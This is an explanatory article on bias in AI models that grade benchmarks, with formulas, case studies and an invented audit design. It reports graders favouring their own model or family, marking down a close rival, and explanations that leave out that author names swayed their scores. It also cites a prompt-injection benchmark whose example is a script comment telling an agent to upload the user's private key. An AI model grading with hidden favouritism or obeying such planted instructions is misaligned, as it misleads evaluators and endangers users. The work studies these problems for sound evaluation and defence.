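A panel can still be worth its cost even if it is no more accurate than its best member, because it limits how much any one model can favour itself. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, uses a cheaper safeguard. When the grader and a candidate come from the same developer, it also reports that candidate's rank under a second grader.

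Pombal and colleagues also tried dropping the criteria on which graders disagreed most, which reduced the average ratio on IFEval. But graders can also agree on a wrong verdict. On the code tests that every candidate failed, the five largest graders agreed more often than chance would predict. The right verdict on those tests was always "fail", so the excess agreement must come from shared errors. Dropping disputed criteria leaves those errors in the benchmark and may remove hard criteria that separate the best candidates.

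## Benchmarks whose graders also compete, and when rankings change

Some benchmarks use one of the competing models as a grader. Whether this changes the ranking depends on how much the grader's errors raise or lower each candidate's score.

### From error rates to a score

Suppose a candidate's true accuracy is a, and the grader has a false-fail rate of f and a false-pass rate of p on its answers. The candidate gets points for the right answers that the grader passes and for the wrong ones that slip through:

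reported score = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × p

In a hypothetical benchmark, candidate A answers 60% of the questions correctly and candidate B answers 64%. The grader wrongly fails 3% of each candidate's correct answers. It has no answer key and shares many of A's blind spots, so it passes 15% of A's wrong answers but only 2% of B's. The researchers then give the grader a key, which cuts A's false-pass rate to 3% and leaves the other rates unchanged.

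| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| Score without a key | 58.2 + 6.0 = 64.2 | 62.1 + 0.7 = 62.8 |
| Score with a key | 58.2 + 1.2 = 59.4 | 62.1 + 0.7 = 62.8 |

Without the key, the weaker candidate wins by 1.4 points. With it, B leads by 3.4.

A's score fell by 4.8 points, more than the true gap between the two candidates, although none of its answers changed. Scores from graders with different information are therefore not comparable. If A's developer reports A's 64.2 from a grader without a key next to B's published 62.8 from a grader with one, A appears to be the better model.

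If the grader has the same error rates for both candidates, the order stays correct. The formula can be rearranged as p + a × (1 − f − p), so

reported gap = true gap × (1 − f − p)

If the grader passed 15% of both candidates' wrong answers, A would score 64.2 and B 67.5, and the true gap of 4 points would shrink to 3.3. Equal error rates could reverse the order only if f and p added up to more than 100%, meaning the grader passed wrong answers more often than right ones. But a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so even a fair grader makes a benchmark less useful if its error rates are high.

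The closer two candidates are in accuracy, the smaller the difference in false-pass rates needed to reverse their ranking. In the example, A overtakes B once A's false-pass rate exceeds 11.5%. If B actually answered only 61% of the questions correctly, A would need a false-pass rate of only 4.4%.

The better the candidates are, the more false fails matter relative to false passes. If a candidate is right 95% of the time, raising its false-pass rate by 10 points adds only half a point to its score, because few of its answers are wrong. Raising its false-fail rate by 10 points lowers its score by 9.5 points. On a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved, false fails, including those caused by wrong answer keys, can therefore decide the ranking.

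### K-Bench: two contestants among three graders

In August 2026, *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that scientists and other users had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research agent. Most requests came with files, and none had a reference answer. Three models each graded all 1,602 runs. Two of these graders, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models being tested. The third, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, was not tested.

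Each grader had the user's request, the final answer, a log of everything the candidate did and access to the files it produced. It also had a rubric with eight dimensions, such as scientific accuracy, communication and honesty. The rubric was the same for every request, so it didn't list the facts that a good answer should contain. The graders gave each run an overall score from 0 to 10, where 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

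These are the average scores of the five best candidates.

| Candidate | Graded by GPT-5.6 Sol | Graded by Qwen3.8 Max | Graded by Grok 4.5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.20 | 8.01 | 8.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.29 | 8.15 | 7.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.71 | 7.49 | 7.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | 7.81 | 7.54 | 7.17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.46 | 7.26 | 6.96 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest grader overall, so comparing its score for itself with the other graders' scores would hide any favouritism. Brueckner and colleagues instead compared how far each grader placed itself above the other candidates with how far the other graders placed it above them:

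self-preference = (own score for itself − own average for the others) − (other graders' score for it − their average for the others)

For GPT-5.6 Sol this is (7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = 0.83 points, and for Grok 4.5 it is (7.26 − 6.11) − (6.80 − 5.76) = 0.11 points.

Each contestant's "other graders" include the other contestant, which could distort the comparison. Using only Qwen3.8 Max, the one grader that wasn't competing, gives 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.06 for Grok 4.5, so Grok shows no sign of favouring itself.

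The 0.83 probably understates how much GPT-5.6 Sol favors itself. The other graders scored the weakest candidates near the bottom of the scale, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not score them much lower, which makes it look less strict with others than it was. Compared with how it treated the four best candidates from other companies, the advantage it gives itself is about 1.3 points.

### How one grader decided first place

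GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the combined ranking, 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, but it was the only grader that ranked itself first. The other two ranked Claude higher, and their scores alone would put Claude ahead, 8.22 to 8.11.

Self-preference explains only part of this reversal. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been as strict with itself as it was on average with the other eight candidates, its combined score would have been 7.76, still ahead of Claude's 7.61. If it had been as strict with itself as with the four best candidates from other companies, the two would have been nearly tied. Its low score for Claude matters at least as much. It gave Claude 1.82 points less than the other graders did, a larger difference than for any other candidate. A grader that also competes can win by marking down its closest rival as well as by marking itself up, so a measure based only on the score it gives itself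 will miss part of the effect.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores may also have been accurate. The three graders disagreed most about scientific accuracy, where two graders' scores for the same run differed by 1.47 points on average. A grader that is better at science would find more errors, so it would look unusually strict, and it would make fewer of those errors itself. But the same scores would result if it missed its own scientific mistakes and caught those of other models. No person scored any of the runs, so the data can't show which explanation is correct.

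The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked it second of the nine, while both other graders ranked it fourth. Sol may favor models from its own family, or it may rate Luna highly because the two share an approach to scientific work.

The winner also depends on how the researchers combine the verdicts. Each grader recorded whether a run would fully satisfy the user. By majority vote, 75% of Claude's runs pass, compared with 71% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If all three graders must agree, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 56% to 23%. The ranking changes because GPT-5.6 Sol cast the only rejection in 311 of the 335 runs that two graders accepted and one rejected. Those runs pass by majority vote but fail when all three graders must accept them.

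The ranking was much more stable below the top. The three graders' orderings of the nine models had a concordance of 0.955, where 1 means identical orderings. Brueckner and colleagues treat first place as unresolved, which seems right. They suggest that a later edition either exclude contestants as graders or add enough neutral graders to outnumber them.

### Eleven models that grade one another

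When every candidate also grades every other candidate, researchers can estimate the self-preference of all of them at once. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models answered 300 questions under 16 conditions, such as seeing a whole picture or only its separate layers. Each model then graded all 158,400 conversations, including its own, by comparing the final answer with a reference answer.

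For each pair of grader and candidate, the researchers calculated

remainder = pass rate in this pair − candidate's average over all graders − grader's average over all candidates + overall average

Suppose a grader passes 52% of its own answers, while the 11 graders, including this one, pass 40% of those answers on average. Across all models' answers, this grader passes 55% and the average across graders is 50%. It is 5 points more lenient than average, so without self-preference it should pass about 45% of its own answers. The remaining 7 points are its self-preference.

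All 11 models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The margin ranged from 0.5 points for Ministral-3-8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average falls to about 1.6 points.

Self-grading lifted the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but Ministral-3-8B, the second weakest on complete images, had the smallest self-preference of all. One extreme case doesn't establish Teja and colleagues' conclusion that self-grading lifts the bottom of the ranking, although a small Gemma model also raised its own HealthBench score by more than 10 points. Self-grading can still reverse the order of the two weakest models. On complete images, the majority of graders put Qwen at 40.8% and Ministral at 46.3%. If their self-preference was the same there as over all conditions, letting each grade itself would put Qwen about 7 points ahead, before counting any difference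 in leniency.

These differences remained even though every grader had the answer key. Some may come from blind spots rather than favouritism, because subtracting a grader's general leniency doesn't remove the effect of a blind spot.

The key also didn't make the graders equally lenient. The strictest passed 40.4% of all answers, and the most lenient passed 72.0% of the same answers. The candidates' average scores varied slightly less, from 33.4% to 62.9%, so changing the grader could move a score about as much as changing the candidate. All 11 graders agreed on only 27.8% of a sample of 400 conversations, but their majority vote matched human verdicts on 96.0% of the sample, compared with 92.5% for the best single grader.

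This spread in leniency undermines the paper's comparison of open models with two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The open models' scores come from the majority vote of 11 graders, while, according to the appendix, the closed models graded themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 69.3% on complete images, just behind four open models, the best of which scored 72.9%, but differences this small mean little when the scores come from different graders.

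### How often the panel changes the winner

Family preference can affect a ranking even when no model grades its own answers. Awuni and colleagues found that graders from four model families favoured their own family by 6.7 points on average. They also compared the outcomes of different grading panels, using a panel with one grader from each family as the standard. When one grader on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, the outcome differed from the standard panel's in 18.5% of comparisons.

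That 18.5% may not all be family preference, because panels also differ in how reliable their graders are. A Gemma-only panel disagreed with the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, but Gemma also gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.8% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

Gemma must often have picked an answer because of its position, since random inconsistency alone can't produce a rate that high. A grader that picks its preferred answer with probability q each time contradicts itself with probability 2 × q × (1 − q), which is never more than 50%. If position were the only influence, Gemma would have to pick the first answer about 88% of the time to contradict itself this often.

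The researchers counted such contradictions as ties, which also hides any real preference in those pairs. For pairs where graders gave the same verdict in both orders, the average family preference was 21.1 points. These pairs aren't a random sample, and the more consistent graders contribute more of them, so that figure isn't a better estimate for all pairs.

Graders may prefer answers from their own model family because the wording is familiar. They assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they assigned to other text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of sharing a family by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since good answers might also be more predictable, but researchers could test it by varying how familiar the wording is.

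The 6.7-point preference that Awuni and colleagues found is larger than the 2.6 points among the vision-language models, even though it is for answers from models related to the grader rather than the grader's own. Their prompts were open-ended, while the vision-language graders had reference answers. This fits the idea that reference answers limit favouritism, but the models, tasks and measures also differ.

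### INFUSE: a small preference and a bigger problem

Other benchmarks that used a contestant as the grader have found much less favouritism. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions hidden in files, web pages or program output can hijack an AI agent. For example, a comment in a script might tell the agent to upload the user's private key. GPT-4o-mini was one of the 19 candidates and also graded every run. It used the full record of the run and a rubric that counts a run as compromised only if the hidden instruction influenced what the agent did or decided.

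As a check for bias, graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged the same 2,996 runs. GPT-4o-mini reported a compromise rate 1.0 point below the average of the other two graders for GPT-family agents, and 1.5 points above it for all other agents. This made it about 2.4 points more lenient towards its own family (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

The three graders ranked the candidates similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.95. GPT-4o-mini graded itself second-worst in the main table, with 33.8% of its runs compromised, though this doesn't rule out some self-preference.

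Nguyen and colleagues note that 2.4 points is small compared with the differences between models, whose compromise rates range from 3.2% to 41.9%. But there are 19 models in that range, so adjacent models in the ranking are only about 2 points apart on average. A 2.4-point preference won't make a vulnerable model look safe, but it could decide which of two close models ranks higher, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are tied at 8.4%. The researchers give no margin of error for the 2.4 points, and when GPT-4o-mini judged 388 runs a second time, it gave the same verdict on only 90.2% of them.

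A more serious problem is that GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs that human annotators considered compromised (40%) and wrongly flagged 13 of the 151 others (about 9%). If these error rates replace f and p in the gap formula, a true difference of 20 points between two models shrinks to about 10. The rates are probably higher than on typical runs, because the researchers deliberately included many runs on which the graders had disagreed. On the same sample, the majority vote of the three graders agreed with people far better (kappa 0.92) than GPT-4o-mini alone did (0.53). For this benchmark, using three graders seems worthwhile mainly because it reduces grading errors, and secondarily because it reduces favouritism.

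### A grader that was stricter with its own family

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) found no sign that a grader with a detailed answer key favored models from its own family. The benchmark tests whether assistants leave out important warnings after storing a note such as "prefers short, simple answers". In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator during a storm. The answer key lists the critical points, including never running the generator in the garage because of carbon monoxide.

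Two graders, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash, marked each critical point as present, vague or absent in the answer. Both received the information the assistant had stored about the user's circumstances, but not the answer's test condition. One of the five candidates, GPT-6 Luna, belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna.

GPT-5.6 Luna graded all five candidates more strictly than Qwen did, and the gap was largest for GPT-6 Luna, a related model. GPT-5.6 Luna marked 62% of the critical points in GPT-6 Luna's answers as present, while Qwen marked 82%. For the other four candidates, GPT-5.6 Luna's figure was 12 to 18 points below Qwen's.

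Two graders are too few to show which one graded GPT-6 Luna differently. Qwen might have graded it unusually leniently, or GPT-6 Luna's answers might often have implied critical points that the stricter grader credited only when they were stated clearly. Neither possibility suggests that GPT-5.6 Luna favoured its family.

Cahyono also argues that the scoring rule limits any self-preference, because an answer loses credit for a missing point only if both graders mark it absent. This rule protects candidates from a grader that is too harsh but not from one that is too generous, because a grader that favours a related model could prevent the penalty by itself by marking the point as present. To limit favouritism, the benchmark should exclude graders related to a candidate from scoring it, or report each grader's scores separately.

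Even a small preference could have changed the order of the top two models. GPT-6 Luna came first, leaving out critical points without telling the user in 7% of answers, and Claude Haiku 5.5 came second with 8%. The two swapped places between the benchmark's two batches of scenarios, so they are best treated as tied.

### Graders that see the author's name

In most of these studies, a grader could recognise an answer only by its style or content. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested what happens when the author's name is visible. They asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that work with files and code, to grade a spreadsheet of answers that were labelled as coming from different models but were all written by one.

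One model wrote all the answers, so neither a shared blind spot nor a real difference between authors can explain why some labels consistently receive higher scores.

All the coding agents gave higher scores to answers labelled as the work of more capable models. A person who had to guess an answer's quality might reasonably do the same, but on a benchmark this gives models extra points for their existing reputation. The agents also tended to favour their own company's models. Claude Code scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 higher than those labelled GPT-4o, and Codex did the opposite on one of the two datasets.

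The agents' explanations to the user mostly didn't mention that the names had influenced the scores, so reading a grader's explanations is not a reliable way to detect the problem. Swapping the labels and grading the same answers again would be a better test.

Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, so it is safer to remove the names. This takes some care when graders can open files. In K-Bench, the researchers also replaced folder names with codes, deleted model names from the candidates' own text and hid the cost per token, which can identify the company that charges it.

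## A worked audit of a grader

Most of the experiments so far varied either what the grader saw or whose answers it graded. Someone who runs a benchmark can vary both together and measure how much of a grader's bias toward its own model family disappears when it gets an answer key. The benchmark in this example and all its numbers are imaginary.

### The crossed design

The benchmark consists of short factual questions with answers that people have checked. Grader J comes from the same developer as some of the candidates, and grader K comes from a developer with no candidates in the benchmark. People have also marked the candidates' answers, so the auditors know which are wrong. The auditors draw 500 wrong answers from the candidates made by J's developer and 500 from the other candidates. Both graders mark all 1,000, once with the answer key and once without it.

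| Wrong answers passed (invented) | From J's family | From other candidates | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, no key | 120 (24%) | 60 (12%) | 12 |
| K, no key | 70 (14%) | 60 (12%) | 2 |
| J, with key | 30 (6%) | 15 (3%) | 3 |
| K, with key | 20 (4%) | 15 (3%) | 1 |

The extra favour that J shows its own family, compared with K, is

excess = (J's rate for its family − J's rate for others) − (K's rate for J's family − K's rate for others)

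This is (24 − 12) − (14 − 12) = 10 points without the key and (6 − 3) − (4 − 3) = 2 points with it.

Comparing J's family with the other candidates removes the effect of J's general leniency. K also passes slightly more of the wrong answers from J's family, so those mistakes are probably a little more convincing to any grader. Subtracting K's difference from J's corrects for that. The other candidates must exclude K's relatives, because if K favoured them, its difference would shrink and J's excess would look too large.

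The auditors should repeat all this with right answers, because a grader can also favour its family by wrongly failing fewer of them.

### What the fall and the remainder mean

The key supplies an answer that J and its relatives may both lack, so it should remove most of the false passes that come from shared ignorance. A preference for the family's wording doesn't depend on ignorance, so it can remain when J has the key. On this reading, about 8 of the 10 points came from shared ignorance, and the other 2 suggest favouritism.

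The fall has other possible causes. J may favour its family only when it is unsure of the answer, in which case giving it the key would stop the favouritism. The key also made J more accurate with everyone's answers. Cutting every rate in the table to a quarter would have reduced the excess to 2.5 points, close to what happened. J passed its family's wrong answers twice as often as the others', both with and without the key.

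A more direct check is to ask J the questions beforehand, without showing it a key or a candidate's answer. Suppose J gives the same wrong answer as its relative in 200 of the 500 cases. If J, grading without a key, passes 100 of those 200 and only 20 of the other 300, shared mistakes account for most of its false passes. If it passes about 24% of each group, shared mistakes don't account for most of them.

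The same split helps to explain the remainder. If J has the key and passes 18 of the 200 shared mistakes (9%) but only 12 of the other 300 (4%), it is probably overriding the key with its own answers, which isn't favouritism.

Mistakes in the human marking can also leave a remainder. Suppose 10 of the 500 "wrong" answers from J's family are actually right, and J passed all ten while K passed four. Without those ten, J's rate is 20 out of 490 and K's is 16 out of 490, so the excess falls from 2 points to 0.8. A 2% error rate in the human marking is enough to cause this, and audits found far higher error rates in some of the answer keys of *Humanity's Last Exam*.

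### How many wrong answers the audit needs

The remaining 2-point excess could also be chance. If all the verdicts are independent, the 95% interval is about 4 to 16 points for the 10-point excess and −1.4 to 5.4 points for the 2-point excess. The second interval includes zero, so 500 wrong answers per group can't show whether any favour is left.

To compare two false-pass rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of wrong answers needed in each group is roughly

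n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a 3% rate from a 5% rate takes 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) / 0.0004, or about 1,500 wrong answers per group. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

The crossed comparison combines four rates, each with its own sampling error. Detecting the 2-point excess in the table would take about 3,000 wrong answers per group if each rate came from a separate set of answers. But J and K mark the same answers, so an unusually tricky set affects both, and much of this error cancels if they usually agree. Suppose both graders, with the key, pass 15 of the family's wrong answers, J alone passes 15 and K alone passes 5. Among the other candidates' wrong answers, both pass 10 and each grader alone passes 5. These counts match the table. With this much agreement,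 about 1,200 wrong answers per group would be enough. A small pilot can show how often the graders agree.

Repeated questions have the opposite effect, because three related candidates may all fail the same question in the same way. If a grader's verdicts on their answers correlate at 0.5, the three answers count as only 1.5 independent ones under the formula Kohli used for voting panels, so the audit would need twice as many answers.

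Strong candidates also give few wrong answers. A candidate that is right 80% of the time has to answer 7,500 questions to produce 1,500 wrong answers, and one that is right 95% of the time has to answer 30,000.

### Further probes

After removing the key, the auditors can try four more changes, one at a time.

Next, the auditors replace the correct key with a plausible false one on a few hundred questions and count how often each grader's verdict follows it. In earlier experiments, some graders nearly always followed a false key and others often rejected answers that matched it, so J has to be tested directly. If J nearly always follows the false key, it probably doesn't override correct keys often either, and the remainder needs another explanation.

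Then the auditors hide the authors' names, including any in file names or in the answers themselves. If the names were already hidden, they can instead add labels, correct on half the answers and swapped on the rest, to see how much a leak would affect the grades.

The next step is to have a model from neither family rewrite every answer in the same plain style and at a similar length. People then need to check a sample to confirm that the wrong answers are still wrong in the same way. This step matters because graders can favour one style over another. In Soumik (2026), also called *Judging the Judges* but unrelated to the paper by Thakur and colleagues, style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across five graders, where 0 means no preference. It mostly favoured formatted text over plain prose. The bias from the order of the answers was at most 0.04.

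Graders also differed in their preferences for length. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. This is a problem for the crossed design, because subtracting K's difference removes only the preferences J and K share. If J prefers long answers, K doesn't, and J's family writes long answers, the audit will show an excess that comes from length, not favouritism.

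Finally, people mark a random sample from every cell by hand, including right answers, without seeing the author or the graders' verdicts. This catches errors in the original marking and provides the rates needed to correct the benchmark's scores. With a false-fail rate f and a false-pass rate p, the ranking formula from the previous section can be rearranged as

true accuracy = (reported score − p) / (1 − f − p)

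*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an uncorrected score is too high for candidates whose true accuracy is below p / (p + f) and too low for those above it, where p is the share of wrong answers the grader passes and f is the share of right answers it fails. If p is 6% and f is 3%, the threshold is 67%. A candidate that is right half the time would score 51.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 87.9%.

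People have to check more answers when the grader is less accurate. If a grader marks both correct and incorrect answers accurately with probability q, the corrected score is less biased than the raw one once people have checked more than roughly 2q / (2q − 1)² answers. This is about 3 answers for q = 0.9 and 110 for q = 0.55. These are the minimums for reducing bias, and a precise estimate takes many more.

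The auditors should estimate f and p separately for J's family, because a single correction for all candidates would not remove J's bias toward that family. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the grader's error rates in its estimate of a candidate's performance, and one version allows those rates to vary between groups of outputs.

### A regression for the whole audit

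Subtracting percentages becomes awkward when an audit has many graders, repeated questions and answers of different lengths. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose fitting a single regression to all the verdicts. For passes and fails it would be

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader term + candidate term + grader–candidate term

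The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share passed divided by the share failed. The grader term measures leniency, and the candidate term measures how readily graders in general pass that candidate's answers. The last term covers any effect specific to one pairing of grader and candidate, including self-preference. For scores from 1 to 10, a related version allows the step from 5 to 6 to differ in size from the step from 9 to 10.

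This regression has more terms than there are grader–candidate pairs, so the estimate of any single grader–candidate term depends partly on the analyst's starting assumptions. The crossed design's double subtraction is safer because the other terms cancel.

With the key, J's excess falls by 80% in percentage points but only by about a third in log-odds, from 0.66 to 0.43. Percentage points measure how much the favour changes a benchmark score. Log-odds are better for comparing the strength of a preference when the key has made all errors rarer. The 95% intervals in log-odds are roughly 0.2 to 1.2 without the key and −0.5 to 1.4 with it, so we can't conclude from this imaginary audit that the key weakened J's preference.

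Extra terms can account for the difficulty of each question, the length of each answer and whether the grader had the key. Dubois and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which effects are too small to matter, for example those between −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds. The auditors could then call J fair only if the whole interval fell inside that range, which would take far more than 500 wrong answers per group.

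All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they aren't evidence about real graders, but one shows how an audit could mistake a constant difference in scores for serious disagreement. A standard measure of agreement between graders came out below zero, mostly because people gave consistently higher scores than the language models did. Removing those constant differences made agreement much better.

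### Testing whether two models' errors are dependent

The crossed design works best if K doesn't make the same mistakes as J's family. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to test for shared mistakes.

They first check whether two models fail the same questions too often. They measure each question's difficulty by how many of the other models fail it, and estimate each model's chance of failing at that difficulty. If these chances are p₁ and p₂, two independent models both fail with probability p₁ × p₂. The test averages the following over all questions:

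share of other models that were right × (joint failure − p₁ × p₂)

Here "joint failure" is 1 if both models failed and 0 otherwise. The weighting counts joint failures on easy questions more heavily, because question difficulty can't explain them. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 easy questions. If their failures were independent, both would fail the same 10 or so questions. Suppose they actually share 25 failures. To judge whether that is too many, the researchers simulate independent models many times and count how often they share at least 25. They also correct for testing many pairs of models, some of which would look dependent by chance.

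The second test uses only the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. It checks whether the two models chose the same wrong option more often than the other models' choices would predict. Tieman and Markou used a similar test.

This prediction can be unreliable on easy questions because few other models fail them. The researchers add one imaginary choice to each wrong option so that none has a probability of zero. Suppose only two other models failed a question with nine wrong options, and both chose the same tempting answer. Its estimated probability is 3 out of 11, or 27%, even if nearly every model that fails would choose it. A match on that answer will then seem more surprising than it is.

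Among 18 models, the second test found the strongest dependence between two Llama models, but GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet also chose the same wrong options more often than expected. A grader from a rival developer may therefore not be neutral. If K shares some of the mistakes of J's family, subtracting K's difference removes part of what the audit is meant to measure.

Kuai and colleagues also looked at precision, the share of answers passed by the grader that are correct. When a candidate's errors were more dependent on the grader's, the grader's precision for that candidate tended to be lower than its overall precision. The correlations were 0.51 and 0.52 for the two tests on new multiple-choice questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on mathematics.

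Some of this may reflect weak candidates. A grader that fails 10% of right answers and passes 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 95% for a candidate that is right 80% of the time, but only 82% for one that is right half the time. Weak candidates also share more failed questions with the grader, which can raise both dependence scores. A simpler measure, how often two models match when both are wrong, had no significant association with precision. The false-pass rates in the crossed design avoid the problem of differing candidate accuracy because they count only wrong answers.

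### In-family and neutral graders in a dental coach

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) used a similar design to compare two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students, one based on IBM's Granite and the other on Alibaba's Qwen. Each model answered 200 test scenarios. The graders included a larger Qwen model, a larger Granite model and, as the neutral control, Google's Gemma. They scored the answers on seven qualities, most of them from 0 to 1.

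The researchers repeated the double subtraction with average scores instead of false-pass rates. On safety, the Qwen grader scored the Qwen coach 0.024 higher than the Granite coach, and Gemma scored it 0.014 higher. The difference between these two gaps is 0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.045. On correctness, the Qwen grader was significantly stricter with its own family than Gemma was, by 0.050. None of the 14 comparisons, which covered two in-family graders and seven qualities, showed significant favouritism.

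With 200 answers per coach, a small preference could easily have gone unnoticed. The coaches may also have lost some of their family's style, because both had trained on responses written by Claude. Grading with and without a reference answer can't be compared either, because the graders saw one, also written by Claude, for correctness and completeness but not for the other five qualities. No dental expert has graded the answers, so nobody knows which ones the graders wrongly passed.

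The study also shows that an audit's result can depend heavily on the choice of outside grader. Qwen reported invented claims in the Qwen coach's answers 3.0 percentage points more often than in the Granite coach's. Gemma's difference was 2.5 points, so Qwen showed no favour to its own family when compared with Gemma. But GPT-6.1 Sol's difference was 17.5 points, and with it as the control, Qwen would have appeared to favour its own family by 14.5 points. An audit should therefore use at least two outside graders and report the excess against each.

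### How many human labels a grader can save

Marking by hand is expensive, so benchmark builders might hope that a grader with known error rates could replace most of it. Usually, the grader marks many answers and people mark a small random sample of them. Researchers use the sample to estimate how far off the grader's average score is, then subtract that error from the overall result.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much a grader can reduce the need for human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, no unbiased method that uses a random sample can increase the effective number of human labels by more than a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²). This factor is at most 2 if the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the candidate's answers. In that case, a thousand human labels combined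 with any number of grader verdicts give an estimate no more precise than two thousand human labels would give alone.

On MMLU, where the graders used their own answers as the answer key, pass-or-fail verdicts exceeded that limit only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts never exceeded it.

Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than answering, and an answer key can make grading that easy. The table applies their formula to J's verdicts on its own family, assuming that J also marks 3% of right answers wrong.

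| Largest possible saving factor (invented rates) | Candidate is right 80% of the time | Candidate is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| J without the key | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| J with the key | 4.8 | 2.3 |

The key helps in both cases, but less for the stronger candidate, because J's few errors are large compared with the candidate's few failures.

Even if a grader usually agrees with people, skipping the human labels is risky. A grader that agrees with people on 97% of each candidate's answers can still score a candidate 3 points too high or too low, so it could reverse the order of two candidates almost 6 points apart. Agreement alone guarantees the right order for two candidates 1 point apart only if it is above 99.5% for each candidate.
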